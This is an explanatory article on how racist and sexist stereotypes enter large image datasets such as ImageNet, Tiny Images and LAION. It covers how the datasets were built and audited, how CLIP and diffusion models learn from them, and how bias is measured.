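# Racist and sexist stereotypes in large image datasets and the models trained on them

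## How image models learn from pictures and words

Image models are programs that sort, search or produce pictures. Developers train them on very large collections of pictures with words attached. Some of those words carry racist and sexist stereotypes, which are fixed, generalised beliefs that tie a social group to a trait, a role or a situation. The effects appear in ordinary use. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen-Image, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, for "a mover helping with relocation" and got a man. They then asked for a woman mover and still got a man in every picture they sampled. Another request, which did not mention race, was for a woman in a wedding dress beside a groom at an outdoor ceremony. All four models they tried, including OpenAI's GPT Image 2 and Google's Nano Banana 2, produced a white couple.

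All four are text-to-image models, which produce a picture from a written request called a prompt. Dai and colleagues deliberately looked for stereotyped results. They began with 4,705 scenes built on recorded stereotypes and kept the 1,831 in which Qwen-Image leaned towards the stereotype, so the mover example shows what can happen but not how often it does. Even when the prompt doesn't specify the mover's gender, a realistic picture usually has to show it. The model must fill in that detail, and much of what it draws on comes from its training data.

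### Two kinds of dataset

For most of the 2010s, researchers trained image models on pictures that people had sorted under a fixed list of labels. The standard version of ImageNet, the best-known example, holds 1.28 million training pictures under 1,000 labels, and a model that learns from it can give only those 1,000 answers. Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, saw this as a serious limit, because every further concept needs more labelled pictures. Someone also has to decide what goes on a fixed list. The full ImageNet hierarchy had 2,832 categories for people, according to Birhane, Prabhu and Kahembwe (2021) in *Multimodal datasets*, an audit of a later dataset. Workers sorting photographs could choose only from the labels they were given.

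An image-text pair is a picture stored with the words that accompanied it on a web page, so it requires no list of categories and no sorting. Often those words are the alt text, a description the page's author adds so that screen readers can read it aloud to blind visitors or browsers can display it when the image does not load. Search engines also use alt text, which gives authors a reason to fill it with keywords.

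Many large public collections of such pairs begin with Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation that copies web pages and publishes a snapshot of them about once a month. A snapshot can cover some 3 billion pages. *LAION-5B*, by Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, describes how they turned this archive into the dataset of the same name. Their software searched the pages' code for images with alt text, guessed the language of the text and downloaded the images. It dropped any pair with fewer than five characters of text or an image smaller than 5 kilobytes. A last filter cut about 50 billion candidates to 5.85 billion pairs, of which 2.32 billion have English text and make up LAION-2B. An earlier release, LAION-400M, has about 400 million pairs.

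A person looking at one image-text pair per second would need about 185 years to get through LAION-5B. The makers of the dataset therefore leave the choice of words to whoever wrote each web page, and that person was probably not thinking about training a model.

Private collections are built in much the same way. Radford and colleagues at OpenAI gathered 400 million pairs by searching for text that contained one of 500,000 queries, drawn largely from English Wikipedia, with at most 20,000 pairs per query. OpenAI did not release the collection, which is partly why outside auditors have put so much effort into LAION's.

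### CLIP and cosine similarity

Radford and colleagues trained a model called CLIP on those pairs, and later systems use it at several stages. CLIP has two networks. The image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and the text encoder turns a piece of text into a list of the same length. Training adjusts both networks until a picture and its own caption get lists that point in similar directions.

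The measure of closeness is cosine similarity: multiply the two lists entry by entry, add up the products, and divide by the length of each list. Real lists run to hundreds of numbers, but two are enough to see how it works. Suppose a picture of a chef gets the list (3, 4) and the text "a chef in a kitchen" gets (4, 3). Each list has length 5, because 3² + 4² = 5². The similarity is

(3 × 4 + 4 × 3) / (5 × 5) = 24 / 25 = 0.96

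The text "a waiter with a tray", at (0, 5), scores 20/25 = 0.8 against the same picture, and "a lorry on a motorway", at (4, −3), scores 0. A score of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and −1 means they point in opposite directions. Doubling every number in a list doesn't change the score, because the score depends only on direction.

Radford and colleagues trained CLIP on batches of 32,768 picture-text pairs. The pictures and texts in each batch can be paired in just over a billion ways, of which only 32,768 are real pairs. *Generative Models* (2026), a textbook-style account, lays out the similarity scores in a square table with the real pairs on the diagonal. For each picture, the program multiplies the similarity scores by a scaling factor and converts them into probabilities across all the texts in the batch. With the factor at its starting value of about 14 and only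 the three toy texts to choose from, the chef text would get 91% and the waiter text 9%. The penalty is the negative logarithm of the true caption's probability, so it shrinks as that probability approaches 1. The program then repeats the calculation from texts to pictures, and training adjusts both encoders to lower the average of the two penalties.

This procedure counts whatever text came with a picture as the right answer, even if that text is an insult. No step checks whether a caption is accurate or decent.

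After training, CLIP can sort pictures under any labels a user types in. It encodes each label and picks the one closest to the picture. Radford and colleagues matched the accuracy of a well-known ImageNet model this way without using any of ImageNet's 1.28 million training pictures. But CLIP picks one of the labels it is given even if none of them fits, so if a user offers only "doctor" and "thief" for a photograph of a face, it will label the person as one or the other.

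CLIP was also the last filter for LAION-5B. Schuhmann and colleagues computed the cosine similarity of every candidate pair and discarded English pairs below 0.28 and all others below 0.26. This removed around nine in ten pairs, which shows roughly how far real scores are below the toy ones.

### From noise to a picture

Stable Diffusion, a widely used text-to-image model trained on parts of LAION-5B, is a diffusion model. The tutorial *Diffusion Models* (2025) summarizes the idea as "noise in, data out". During training, the program adds a known amount of random noise to a picture, and a network estimates the noise. The estimates become good after the network has trained on enough pictures at every strength of noise. To make a new picture, the program starts from pure noise and removes a little of the estimated noise at each step. Dai and colleagues used 50 steps for Qwen-Image and 28 for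 Stable Diffusion 3.

The prompt comes in through a text encoder, whose output the network receives at every step. In early versions of Stable Diffusion this is CLIP's own text encoder. Many systems then strengthen the prompt's influence with a technique known as guidance. The network makes one estimate with the prompt and one without it, and the program exaggerates the difference:

guided estimate = estimate without prompt + w × (estimate with prompt − estimate without prompt)

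When w = 1, this equals the estimate with the prompt. Dai and colleagues set w to 4 for Qwen-Image and 7 for Stable Diffusion 3, which pushes the picture much further towards what the network has learned to connect with the prompt's words.

A number called the seed fixes the starting noise, so the same prompt gives a different picture with a different seed. One picture therefore proves little about a model. Claims about what a model produces "by default" describe how often something appears in pictures made from many seeds, so careful studies generate hundreds of pictures per prompt.

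Some generators are instead autoregressive, meaning they build their output piece by piece, with each piece depending on the ones before. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT‑4o System Card* (2025) describes the image generator inside GPT-4o as autoregressive, unlike its diffusion-based predecessor, DALL·E.

### Imbalance, association and amplification

People use "bias" for several different measurements, which are easiest to tell apart with an invented dataset. Suppose it has 1,000 pictures of people, 100 of them with "chef" in the caption. A model trained on it then produces 100 pictures for the prompt "a photo of a chef".

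| | Women | Men | Share of women |
|---|---|---|---|
| All people in the dataset | 400 | 600 | 40% |
| Pictures with "chef" in the caption | 30 | 70 | 30% |
| Pictures the model produces for "a photo of a chef" | 15 | 85 | 15% |

The first row shows an imbalance, meaning that one group appears more often than another. The second row shows an association, meaning that a group appears with a word more often than its overall share would predict. If the word "chef" were unrelated to gender, about 60 of the 100 chefs would be men, but 70 are. Either can occur without the other. If 60 of the chefs were men, the dataset would have an imbalance but no association. A dataset of 500 women and 500 men could still have 70 men among its 100 chefs, so equalizing the totals does not by itself weaken the link between a group and a role.

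Bias amplification means that a model's output is more skewed than some stated baseline. Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, take the training data as their baseline and compute

A = |G − 50| − |T − 50|

where G is the percentage of women in the generated pictures and T the percentage in the matching training pictures. For the chefs this gives |15 − 50| − |30 − 50| = 35 − 20, or 15 points of amplification.

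Whether a model appears to amplify a stereotype can depend on the baseline. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) also discuss amplification, but they compare the output with women's share of each job in the United States. If 10% of chefs in the invented country were women, the same 15 pictures would put women 5 percentage points above their share of the workforce.

A figure for amplification means little without knowing the baseline it is measured against, and even a baseline taken from the training data can mislead. Seshadri and colleagues point out that captions often state a person's gender where test prompts do not. Suppose 20 of the 30 women had captions such as "female chef" and 13 of the 70 men had "male chef". Women would appear in 10 of the remaining 67 pictures, whose captions are closer to the prompt. Measured against that 15%, the amplification almost disappears.

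A single photograph of a Black woman captioned with a racial slur adds a stereotype to the data, but it would barely change any percentage in the table.

### Two kinds of harm

Some of the damage comes from how pictures portray a group. If pictures always show movers as men and couples as white, or show women of one ethnic group mostly in sexual ways, viewers absorb those stereotypes. Researchers usually call this representational harm, and it doesn't require a decision about any particular person. Allocative harm comes through such a decision, for example when a system is wrong about the person in a photograph and someone refuses a service or starts an investigation as a result.

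Balestri (2026), in *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People*, makes a related distinction between recognition systems, which misclassify individuals, and generators, which construct portrayals of people. In a 2018 test, for example, commercial gender classifiers misclassified more than 30% of darker-skinned women. The distinction is useful, but it doesn't quite match the one between portrayal and decisions. CLIP can rank photographs for a search page, where the worry is portrayal, but it can also screen photographs of job applicants, where the worry is decisions. Assessing portrayal requires looking at the spread of many pictures, while assessing decisions requires knowing the error rate for each group and what people do with the errors.

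### Perceived gender and perceived race

Nearly all counts of gender and race in this field are based on appearance. A person in a generated image has no identity to ask about, and photographs from the web rarely come with a statement of how the person in them identifies. Studies therefore record perceived gender and perceived race, meaning what an observer or a classifier infers from the picture. This is arguably the right measure for portrayals, since viewers also have only the picture to go by, but it is poor evidence of a photographed person's actual identity.

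Seshadri and colleagues used CLIP to classify faces as male or female and kept only those it classified with a probability of at least 0.9. This removes doubtful classifications, but it probably also removes faces that do not fit either category well. They left out non-binary people altogether, arguing that guessing such an identity from looks risks misrepresenting a marginalised group. The method is also circular, because CLIP helped to select the training pairs, its text encoder processes the prompts, and it then classifies the results.

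Gupta and Brown used DeepFace, a face-analysis program, which labeled each of their 8,100 pictures "Man" or "Woman". One of them checked 50 of the labels by eye and agreed with 48. That is accurate enough to detect a large gap but not a small one, especially because accuracy varies with skin tone, as they acknowledge.

Race is even harder to label. DeepFace's six labels are white, Black, Asian, Indian, Middle Eastern and Latino Hispanic. It has no label for people of mixed descent or Aboriginal Australians, so it assigns them one of the six. Racial categories also vary with time and place, and Balestri reports that several researchers therefore prefer skin tone, which they can measure on a continuous scale. But people with the same skin tone may belong to different racial groups, and lighting, camera and background can shift the apparent tone by more than one step on the Monk scale, a common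 reference chart.

The choice of observer also matters. Dai and colleagues used two automatic judges to label each picture as showing one of two attributes or "neither". For prompts in their race category that left the attribute open, one judge labelled 52% of the pictures "neither" and the other 67%. The method mostly failed for disability, sexual orientation, nationality and socioeconomic status, where both judges labelled over 70% of the pictures "neither". A low count of stereotypes on those subjects may only mean that a picture cannot show the attributes, or that the judge could not detect them.

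## Offensive labels for people in ImageNet and Tiny Images

ImageNet's makers took its labels from WordNet, a dictionary database of English that psychologists and linguists at Princeton University began in 1985. WordNet groups nouns into sets of synonyms, gives each set a short definition and arranges the sets in a hierarchy, so that a greyhound is a kind of dog and a dog is a kind of mammal. ImageNet's makers built the dataset in three steps, and racist and sexist material got in at each one. They turned 21,841 of WordNet's sets into categories, searched the web for pictures of each, and paid crowd workers to confirm the matches. By 2011 they had about 14 million pictures.

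### Nouns, searches and confirmations

A slur is an insult when it labels a photograph of a real person, though dictionaries have good reason to include slurs, since people use them and look them up. In 2009 the ImageNet team dropped every category whose definition contained a warning such as "offensive" or "derogatory". Yang, Qinami and colleagues found in *Towards Fairer Datasets* (2019) that this missed some slurs, as well as categories that had an offensive word among their synonyms.

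The team then entered each category's words, along with translations, into several image search engines. The engines relied mostly on captions and tags, and only about one result in ten was correct. They also tended to return the most distinctive pictures for a word. A search for "Bahamian" returned mainly people in traditional costume, which Bahamians wear only on special occasions, and "mother" returned mainly women holding children.

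Workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, removed the mismatches. Each worker saw one category, its definition and a set of candidate pictures, and clicked on every picture that matched. According to Yang and colleagues, more than 50,000 workers reviewed over 160 million candidates. Workers could not suggest a different label, as Kisel, Volkov and colleagues point out in *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset* (2024). Someone who saw a boy's photograph under "loser" could leave it unclicked but could not relabel it "boy".

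Many of the nouns describe things that a photograph doesn't show. A philanthropist gives money away, so a worker looking for philanthropists has to guess from age, clothes and surroundings, and will probably pick people who match their idea of one. As a safeguard, the team required more agreement between workers for harder categories. But workers who share a stereotype will agree, so this check can favour the most stereotyped pictures. Yang and colleagues describe this effect for "Bahamian", where workers reached agreement only on the most distinctive images. They add that people lean towards answering "yes" in such tasks, especially when a picture fits a stereotype.

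### *Excavating AI* and ImageNet Roulette

For ten years these categories got little attention, because most researchers used only the 1,000-category version of ImageNet, which has just three categories of people: scuba diver, bridegroom and baseball player. The AI researcher Kate Crawford and the artist Trevor Paglen drew public attention to the others in September 2019. Their essay *Excavating AI* describes a smiling woman in a bikini labelled "slattern, slut, slovenly woman, trollop", a child in sunglasses labelled "failure, loser, non-starter, unsuccessful person", and a pregnant woman asleep in an aeroplane seat labelled "snob". The hierarchy of categories also implied judgments, since it placed "hermaphrodite" under "bisexual" and "bisexual" under "sensualist".

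They also trained a model on the people categories alone and put it online as ImageNet Roulette. Users uploaded a photograph, and the model labelled each face the program detected. Ruiz (2019), in *Leading online database to remove 600,000 images*, reported that white users tended to get labels that were merely wrong, such as "pipe smoker" for an editor at a technology magazine. People of colour reported being labelled with racist slurs. One user wrote that every picture he tried was labelled with some word for a Black person, although the model also had labels such as "doctor" and "parent".

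Users chose which ImageNet Roulette results to post, so these reports don't show how often the model produced slurs. A model trained on the 1,000-category version of ImageNet could not have labeled anyone a "loser". But ImageNet Roulette did show that a model trained on labels outside that version can apply offensive ones to people, and many developers had been training models on those labels.

ImageNet's clean-up was already under way when Crawford and Paglen opened an exhibition in Milan, although Ruiz's headline describes ImageNet as removing 600,000 images "after art project reveals its racist bias". Yang and colleagues, whose team includes some of ImageNet's original creators, began their review in September 2018 and disabled downloads of the full dataset in January 2019. They announced their findings on 17 September 2019, five days after the exhibition opened, and the publicity may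 have influenced the timing.

### What the clean-up removed

Twelve graduate students from four countries went through the 2,832 categories of people and flagged any that might cause offence. Crowd workers then rated the rest from 1 to 5 for "imageability", meaning how easily a word calls up a mental picture. Yang and colleagues recommended keeping only categories with an average rating of 4 or more.

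| Verdict | Categories | Pictures | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe | 1,593 | 600,040 | slurs, orphan, Zen Buddhist |
| Safe, but hard to picture | 1,081 | 443,547 | epidemiologist, vegetarian, mover |
| Safe and easy to picture | 158 | 133,697 | gymnast, beekeeper, bridegroom |

Of the 1,593 "unsafe" labels, Ruiz counted 438 as offensive in any context. The other 1,155 were "sensitive", meaning they could offend if applied wrongly. "Orphan", for example, is not a rude word, but a stranger should not apply it to a child on the basis of a photograph. The middle row includes "mover", the job that Qwen-Image illustrated only with men.

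The imageability scores are a rough guide. "Daughter" got a perfect 5, though nothing in a picture distinguishes a daughter from any other girl or woman. Workers may have thought of their own daughters.

Yang and colleagues also tested whether a model could learn the hard-to-picture categories. They trained a classifier on 143 of the safe categories, with 700 pictures for each. It chose the right category for 63.8% of test pictures in the easy-to-picture categories and 53.0% in the hard-to-picture ones. Random guessing would be right less than 1% of the time. So the model found patterns even where the label describes nothing visible. It scored 89% on the category "ancient", meaning a person who lived in ancient times, because the search engines had mostly supplied pictures of ancient artefacts. High accuracy on a label like "philanthropist" would therefore not be evidence that philanthropists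 share a distinctive appearance.

The cleaned version came out in March 2021. ImageNet (2021) reported removing 2,702 categories, but the counts before and after differ by 2,674, which matches the table. The 1,000-category version kept all its categories, but the team released a copy with blurred faces.

In *The Nine Lives of ImageNet*, Luccioni and Crawford (2024) examined the categories that remained after the deletions. The category "rapper" contained only Black men, and "model" consisted almost entirely of sexualised pictures of women, many of them pornographic. ImageNet often stored the same picture under several categories, so 25,593 pictures from the deleted categories remained elsewhere in the dataset. Pictures from "cover girl" were still under "G-string", and pictures from "lover" were still under "bosom".

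Luccioni and Crawford conclude that better lists of words cannot fix this, because the basic mistake is to decide who someone is from a photograph. They ask why a person hanging up laundry should be a "washerwoman". Yang and colleagues agree that even a "safe" label may be useless or unethical to infer from a picture, but they would judge each use separately, such as spotting swimmers for safety monitoring. The objection is strong for "philanthropist", "orphan" and "stranger", and much weaker for "swimmer", which describes what a person is visibly doing. Yang and colleagues wonder whether to replace "basketball player" with a label for a person interacting with a basketball.

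### Tiny Images

Tiny Images also used WordNet, but not crowd workers. *80 million tiny images* describes how Torralba, Fergus and Freeman sent every non-abstract noun in WordNet to seven image search engines over eight months. They shrank the results to 32 × 32 pixels and kept the search word as the label. The dataset contained 79,302,017 pictures under 75,062 nouns. They called the pictures "loosely labeled" and said the dataset was too large for the usual ways of removing mismatches.

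Prabhu and Birhane (2020), in *Large Datasets*, were the first to audit the labels, and they found racist and misogynistic slurs used as ordinary categories. Nearly 2,000 pictures were labelled with one anti-Black slur, according to VentureBeat's *MIT takes down 80 Million Tiny Images data set*. A worker had looked at each ImageNet picture and confirmed its label, but Tiny Images labelled people with slurs only because a search engine had returned their pictures for those words.

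Prabhu and Birhane were as concerned about consent as about the offensive labels. Torralba and colleagues had estimated that 23% of the pictures in Tiny Images, or about 18 million, contained people, and had asked none of those people for permission. Some dataset makers rely on Creative Commons licences, which let others reuse a photograph. But these licences deal with copyright, and the person in the picture has usually not agreed to anything.

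The risk is greater for women. In the 1,000-category ImageNet, Prabhu and Birhane confirmed 62 misogynistic pictures, in categories such as "bikini" and "miniskirt". They included pornography, voyeuristic beach photographs and pictures taken up women's skirts. Prabhu and Birhane could easily identify people in such pictures with a reverse image search engine, which finds other copies of a face online. Most were women, including teachers and medical professionals, and a blackmailer could have found them in the same way. VentureBeat and Biderman and Scheirer's *Pitfalls in Machine Learning Research* (2020) wrongly place the up-skirt photographs in Tiny Images. The error matters because the 2021 clean-up removed categories of people, and these pictures were in categories of clothing.

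Prabhu and Birhane recommended removing the offensive categories from Tiny Images, but its creators withdrew the whole dataset at the end of June 2020, apologised, and asked everyone to delete their copies. In a statement that The Next Web's *MIT removes huge dataset* (2020) reproduces, they said that the pictures were too many and too small for manual inspection to guarantee that everything offensive was removed. The number alone did not rule out inspection, since ImageNet's workers had gone through twice as many candidates. The small size of the pictures is the better reason, because an inspector could easily miss an offensive detail. Torralba and colleagues had shown that people can recognise whole scenes at 32 × 32 pixels but often cannot identify a small object cut out of one.

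### What stayed in use

When a category is deleted from the official download, it remains in existing copies of the dataset, and models already trained on it don't change. Luccioni and Crawford checked 65 pretrained models in timm, a popular library of image models. Only one was trained on the cleaned ImageNet, although 20 of the 65 dated from after its release. Another 24 were trained on the original, 38 on versions that Google or Microsoft had made from it, and two on a version that outside researchers made by removing the smallest categories.

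Developers usually train such a model on the full ImageNet and then retrain it for another task with other labels, so the finished system would rarely call anyone a "loser". Luccioni and Crawford's count is evidence of how widely the removed categories spread, but not of how much harm they did, because the researchers did not measure whether the categories still affect a model after retraining.

Copies of the original are also easy to find. On Hugging Face, a site where developers share models and data, *imagenet-22k-wds* offers all 21,841 categories with a note that some are offensive. In early 2026, Hugging Face's *All the ImageNets* listed 4,930 downloads for that copy, and 189 and 194 for two copies of the cleaned version. These figures probably exaggerate the preference for the original, because anyone who wants the cleaned version can get it from ImageNet's own website.

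Some datasets derived from ImageNet and Tiny Images inherited their offensive labels, and others did not. Prabhu and Birhane found at least 315 of ImageNet's 1,593 unsafe categories, including "bad person" and "mamma's boy", in Tencent ML-Images, a Chinese company's dataset of 18 million pictures. CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, two small datasets that students and researchers still use regularly, took their pictures from Tiny Images, but the CIFAR creators relabelled them, so the slurs did not carry over. CIFAR-10 has only animals and vehicles, but CIFAR-100 has categories such as "woman" and "boy", and the people in those pictures did not consent either.

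Birhane's thesis, *Automating Ambiguity* (2022), reports that two other collections of people's pictures, DukeMTMC and MS-Celeb-1M, stayed available on file-sharing sites after they were withdrawn, and that researchers went on to use them in hundreds of papers. But *An investigation of licensing of datasets for machine learning* (2023) found only four software projects still using MS-Celeb-1M in December 2022, compared with 21 in an earlier study. The later search relied on Google results and could easily have missed some projects, so the actual drop may be smaller.

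Before Tiny Images disappeared, Crawford and Paglen pointed out that withdrawing a dataset completely also prevents outsiders from tracing a model's behaviour back to the pictures and labels it learned from. A public notice at least warns people who come across a copy. *Benchmark Data Repositories for Better Benchmarking* (2024) gives the example of Papers with Code, a research index that kept its page for Tiny Images and added a warning not to use the dataset. According to Crawford and Paglen, when Microsoft took down MS-Celeb-1M, a spokesperson said only that "the research challenge is over", which gave people no reason to delete their copies.

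## How web captions carry stereotypes into the data

ImageNet's labels came from a dictionary, so Yang and colleagues could go through all 2,832 categories of people and mark the slurs. Nobody can do that for LAION-400M, because each of its about 400 million pictures has its own caption. Those captions contain slurs too, but a caption can also add to a stereotype without an offensive word. Whether it does depends largely on why the writer added it and which facts about a person the writer chose to mention.

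### Writing for search engines

Many images on the web have no alt text. According to Buschek and Thorp's *Models All The Way Down*, an investigation of LAION-5B, under 40% of web images have it. The accessibility organisation WebAIM (2025) found that only 18.5% of images on the home pages of a million popular sites lacked it, but home pages probably get more care than other pages, and WebAIM does not count alt text as missing if the designer deliberately left it empty. Of the images with alt text, 13.4% had text of little use, such as the word "image", a file name or a repeat of the neighbouring text. The share of images without alt text fell slightly the next year, according to Nexer Digital's *The WebAIM Million Report 2026* (2026), but the average page also had more images.

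LAION's software collected only images with alt text, so the dataset over-represents people and companies with a reason to write it. Most private individuals don't write any. Birhane and colleagues cite a count of 9.2 million tweets in which 0.1% had alt text. Shops have a strong reason to write it, because it can raise their position in search results. About 140 million pairs in LAION-5B, or 2.4% of the total, come from Shopify, a platform for online shops. Another 155 million come from Pinterest, which takes the captions on its pages from alt text. SlidePlayer, a site for sharing presentations that seems to fill in alt text automatically with words from the slides, supplied 72 million.

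One of Buschek and Thorp's examples is a picture with the alt text "Heart Shaped Sunnies - Chynna Dolls Swimwear". The text gives the product and the brand, and it would be the same whoever wore the sunglasses.

Web authors often know more about their pictures than ImageNet's crowd workers did. *Altogether* (2024), a paper on improving captions, points out that someone who posts a picture of an iguana probably knows that it is an iguana, while a paid annotator might write only "lizard". Similarly, ImageNet's workers had to guess who looked like a philanthropist, but a charity that posts a donor's portrait knows that the person is one. The charity's caption is more accurate than a guess, but it still ties a face to a word that can't be inferred from the picture.

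### When writers mention race

Writers tend to leave out what they take for granted. The clearest evidence comes from COCO, a Microsoft dataset for which crowd workers wrote five captions per photograph. *Understanding and Evaluating Racial Biases in Image Captioning* (2021) searched these captions for racial terms. Workers had used one for 0.54% of the people who appeared Black and 0.03% of those who appeared white, a ratio of 18 to 1. When a worker called someone white, the same caption mentioned a person of another race 26.9% of the time, as in "the white woman and Black woman". Workers seem to have treated white as the default, though they sometimes named it to tell people apart.

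Van Miltenburg (2016), in *Stereotyping and Bias in the Flickr30K Dataset*, studied another set of crowd-written captions. Motherboard reported that workers usually called a white baby just a baby but often mentioned a black baby's race. Workers also invented details, such as one who described a woman and a man talking at work as a boss scolding his employee. In *Cross-linguistic differences and similarities in image descriptions* (2017), Dutch and German workers often assumed that a woman with an infant was its mother, and one German worker described two airline stewards in trouser suits as lesbians.

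If writers mention race only for some people, everyone else makes up a larger share of the images with the plain caption. Suppose 80 of 100 photographs of doctors show white people and 20 show Black people, and writers caption 10 of the 20 "Black doctor" and the other 90 photographs "doctor". White people appear in 80 of those 90, so their share for "doctor" rises from 80% to 89%. At COCO's rate of 0.54%, the shift would be too small to notice. But web authors want to attract visitors, which COCO's workers did not, so they are more likely to name an ethnicity if people search for it.

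Captions written by a model can have the same gap. *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models* (2024) compared the text that several models produced for parallel pictures of Black and white people. The models often used "Black", "African-American", "urban" and "ethnic" for the pictures of Black people, but did not describe white people as "white" or "Caucasian".

### The 2021 audit of LAION-400M

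LAION-400M came with a search page that used CLIP to find the pictures closest to whatever a user typed. Some users soon complained that innocent searches returned pornography. When Birhane and colleagues tried the page on 12 September 2021, searches for "Asian", "Indian", "Nigerian", "aunty", "abuela" (Spanish for "grandmother"), "big" and "small" all returned pictures from pornographic websites. Some results showed rape, and others were manipulated pictures of female celebrities.

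CLIP had picked these results, so the problem could have been the search tool rather than the data. Birhane and colleagues therefore downloaded the captions and web addresses of all 413,871,335 pairs and searched the text directly. They chose three words that had repeatedly brought up explicit pictures: "Latina", "Nun" and "Desi", a word for people and things from South Asia. For each match, they checked whether the caption or the address also contained "porn", "hot", "adult", "xxxx", "sex", "rape" or a common obscenity.

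| Word in caption | Captions | With a sexual term in caption or address | Of these, flagged "NSFW" in the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| Desi | 34,516 | 11,782 (34.1%) | 164 |
| Latina | 37,769 | 10,658 (28.2%) | 918 |
| Nun | 16,766 | 2,761 (16.4%) | 273 |

Only about one caption in 11,000 contains "Latina", but a model can learn what the word goes with mainly from these image-caption pairs, and more than a quarter of them came with sexual terms. One likely reason is that pornographic sites use ethnicity as a selling point. *Flattening Fantasies* (2026) examines the ethnic, racial and gender stereotypes in pornography's titles and nationality tags. A site that sorts its pictures by ethnicity can put "Latina" in thousands of captions, whereas a hospital's website would probably caption a photo of a Colombian surgeon with her name and job.

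The list of sexual terms is crude, and Birhane and colleagues call for more sophisticated methods. It can flag pages that aren't sexual, since "hot" can describe a curry and "adult" can be the size of a nun costume. If the program matched any string of letters and not just whole words, it would also count every address containing "photo", which includes "hot". The list could also miss explicit pages that use other words. The audit gives figures for only these three words, so there is no comparison word such as "European", though "Nun" is a partial substitute. Accidental matches like "photo" should affect all three words about equally, so they can hardly explain why "Desi" has twice the rate of "Nun".

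The dataset's flag caught few of these pairs. LAION's makers had used CLIP to label every picture "NSFW", "UNSURE" or "UNLIKELY". Of the pairs with sexual terms, the flag labeled 8.6% as "NSFW" for "Latina", 9.9% for "Nun" and 1.4% for "Desi". It labeled 79% of the "Desi" pairs "UNLIKELY".

Flagging errors don't explain all of this, because CLIP classified the picture while the word search checked only text. Birhane and colleagues also found many harmless pictures whose captions combined an ordinary description with a string of offensive or pornographic keywords. A filter that checks only the picture would correctly pass these, but the keywords would stay in the training data.

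The word search also doesn't count people whose captions don't mention their ethnicity. A search for "Latina" misses the Colombian surgeon, and a search for "white" would miss nearly all white people. Someone has to examine the pictures to count them.

### Labelling 200 million people

Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues (2025), in *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M*, used automatic tools to label the people in the dataset's pictures. LAION distributes web addresses rather than pictures, and about 9% of the pictures were no longer available when the team downloaded them in September 2022. A detection program drew a box around every person it found. The team dropped boxes with a side shorter than 30 pixels, because automatic gender labels become unreliable below that size. This left 199,931,986 boxes in about 108 million pictures. In a manual check of 200 pictures, the boxes were correct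 in 82.5%. The program had put a box around something that was not a person in 10% and had missed someone in 7.5%.

Girrbach and colleagues had each of three AI models that can answer questions about pictures label the gender in 3 million boxes as "female", "male", "mixed" or "unclear". They then selected 25,000 boxes for each label, nearly all of which the models agreed on, and used most of these to train a smaller, faster classifier. The classifier gave the agreed label for 97.2% of the boxes held back for testing. This test was fairly easy because it left out most of the boxes on which the models disagreed. On two other datasets, labeled by people, the classifier scored 95% and 90%.

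Girrbach and colleagues needed an extra step to label race, for which they used seven labels: Black, East Asian, Latino, Middle Eastern, South Asian, Southeast Asian and White. They searched the captions for country names and ethnic terms, including derogatory ones, and took a million boxes for each group. They kept a box only if all three models assigned it to the group that the caption suggested, and they added boxes that all three labelled "unclear". The classifier they trained on these boxes was right 87.4% of the time.

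The selection favours people whose ethnicity a caption writer chose to mention and three models readily classified. ImageNet's search for "Bahamian" similarly returned mostly people in traditional costume. A classifier trained on such pictures may rely on clothing and setting as well as faces.

Two people then labelled 648 of the pictures by hand. Girrbach and colleagues compared the labels using Cohen's kappa, which measures how far agreement exceeds chance:

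κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A value of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The classifier's agreement with the two people averaged 0.638, and their agreement with each other was 0.654. So the classifier did about as well as a second person, but the two people often disagreed about someone's race, particularly over who was White, Latino or Middle Eastern. The classifier never confused men with women in this check, but when a person was mostly hidden and the human labellers had chosen "unclear", it sometimes guessed the person's gender from clothing.

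About 42% of the boxes show men and 35% show women. Only 17% of the pictures include both, so a caption that mentions a job or a trait often comes with people of just one gender. About 28% of the boxes show white people, roughly four times as many as show Black people, the next largest group. More than half the boxes have no race label because the classifier had too little information to assign one, so white people appear in more than half of the boxes that do have a label.

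### Captions about crime

These shares are the baseline for the next test. Girrbach and colleagues collected all pictures whose captions contained at least one of 63 crime words, such as "burglar", "terrorist" or "bribery". They set aside pictures with unclear or mixed labels and calculated a relative change for each group:

relative change = (share among pictures with crime words / share among all pictures) − 1

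Suppose a group makes up 5% of all the pictures in a dataset and 15% of those with crime words in their captions. Its relative change is 15/5 − 1 = 2, or +200%. A larger group's share falls from 80% to 65%, a relative change of 65/80 − 1, or about −19%. The larger group still appears in more than four times as many of the pictures with crime words as the smaller one. Relative change shows whether a group is over-represented among crime captions, but not whether it makes up most of them.

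| Perceived group | Relative change with crime words |
|---|---|
| Men | +57% |
| Middle Eastern | +206% |
| Black | +51% |
| Southeast Asian | +20% |
| Latino | +19% |
| South Asian | +13% |
| White | −22% |
| East Asian | −22% |

Among the pictures with crime words, the share of people the classifier labelled Middle Eastern was about three times its usual level. Men already appeared in slightly more than half of the pictures with a clear gender, so an increase of 57% brings their share to over 80%.

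Many of these captions may be accurate. "Arrest", "suspect" and "inmate" are standard words in news reports, and LAION-400M comes from web pages that Common Crawl copied between 2014 and 2021, when the war against Islamic State was in the news. English-language websites may also show people from the Middle East mainly in news stories and rarely in adverts or family photographs. In that case, the collection would give a distorted picture of the group even if every caption were true. Researchers would have to read a sample of the captions to find out how much of the +206% comes from false or prejudiced ones. Comparing the captions with actual crime rates would not show this, because editors choose which crimes to cover.

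A crime word in the caption doesn't mean the person in the picture is a criminal. The list includes "prosecution" and "acquittal", so the person could be a lawyer or someone a court has cleared. Someone pictured with the word "assault" could be the victim. Girrbach and colleagues removed ambiguous terms such as "insane", but they kept "battery", "assault" and "warrant", which also appear in captions about artillery batteries, assault rifles and warrant officers. Pictures of soldiers would therefore raise the figure for men, and perhaps the one for people perceived as Middle Eastern if the soldiers were in Iraq or Syria.

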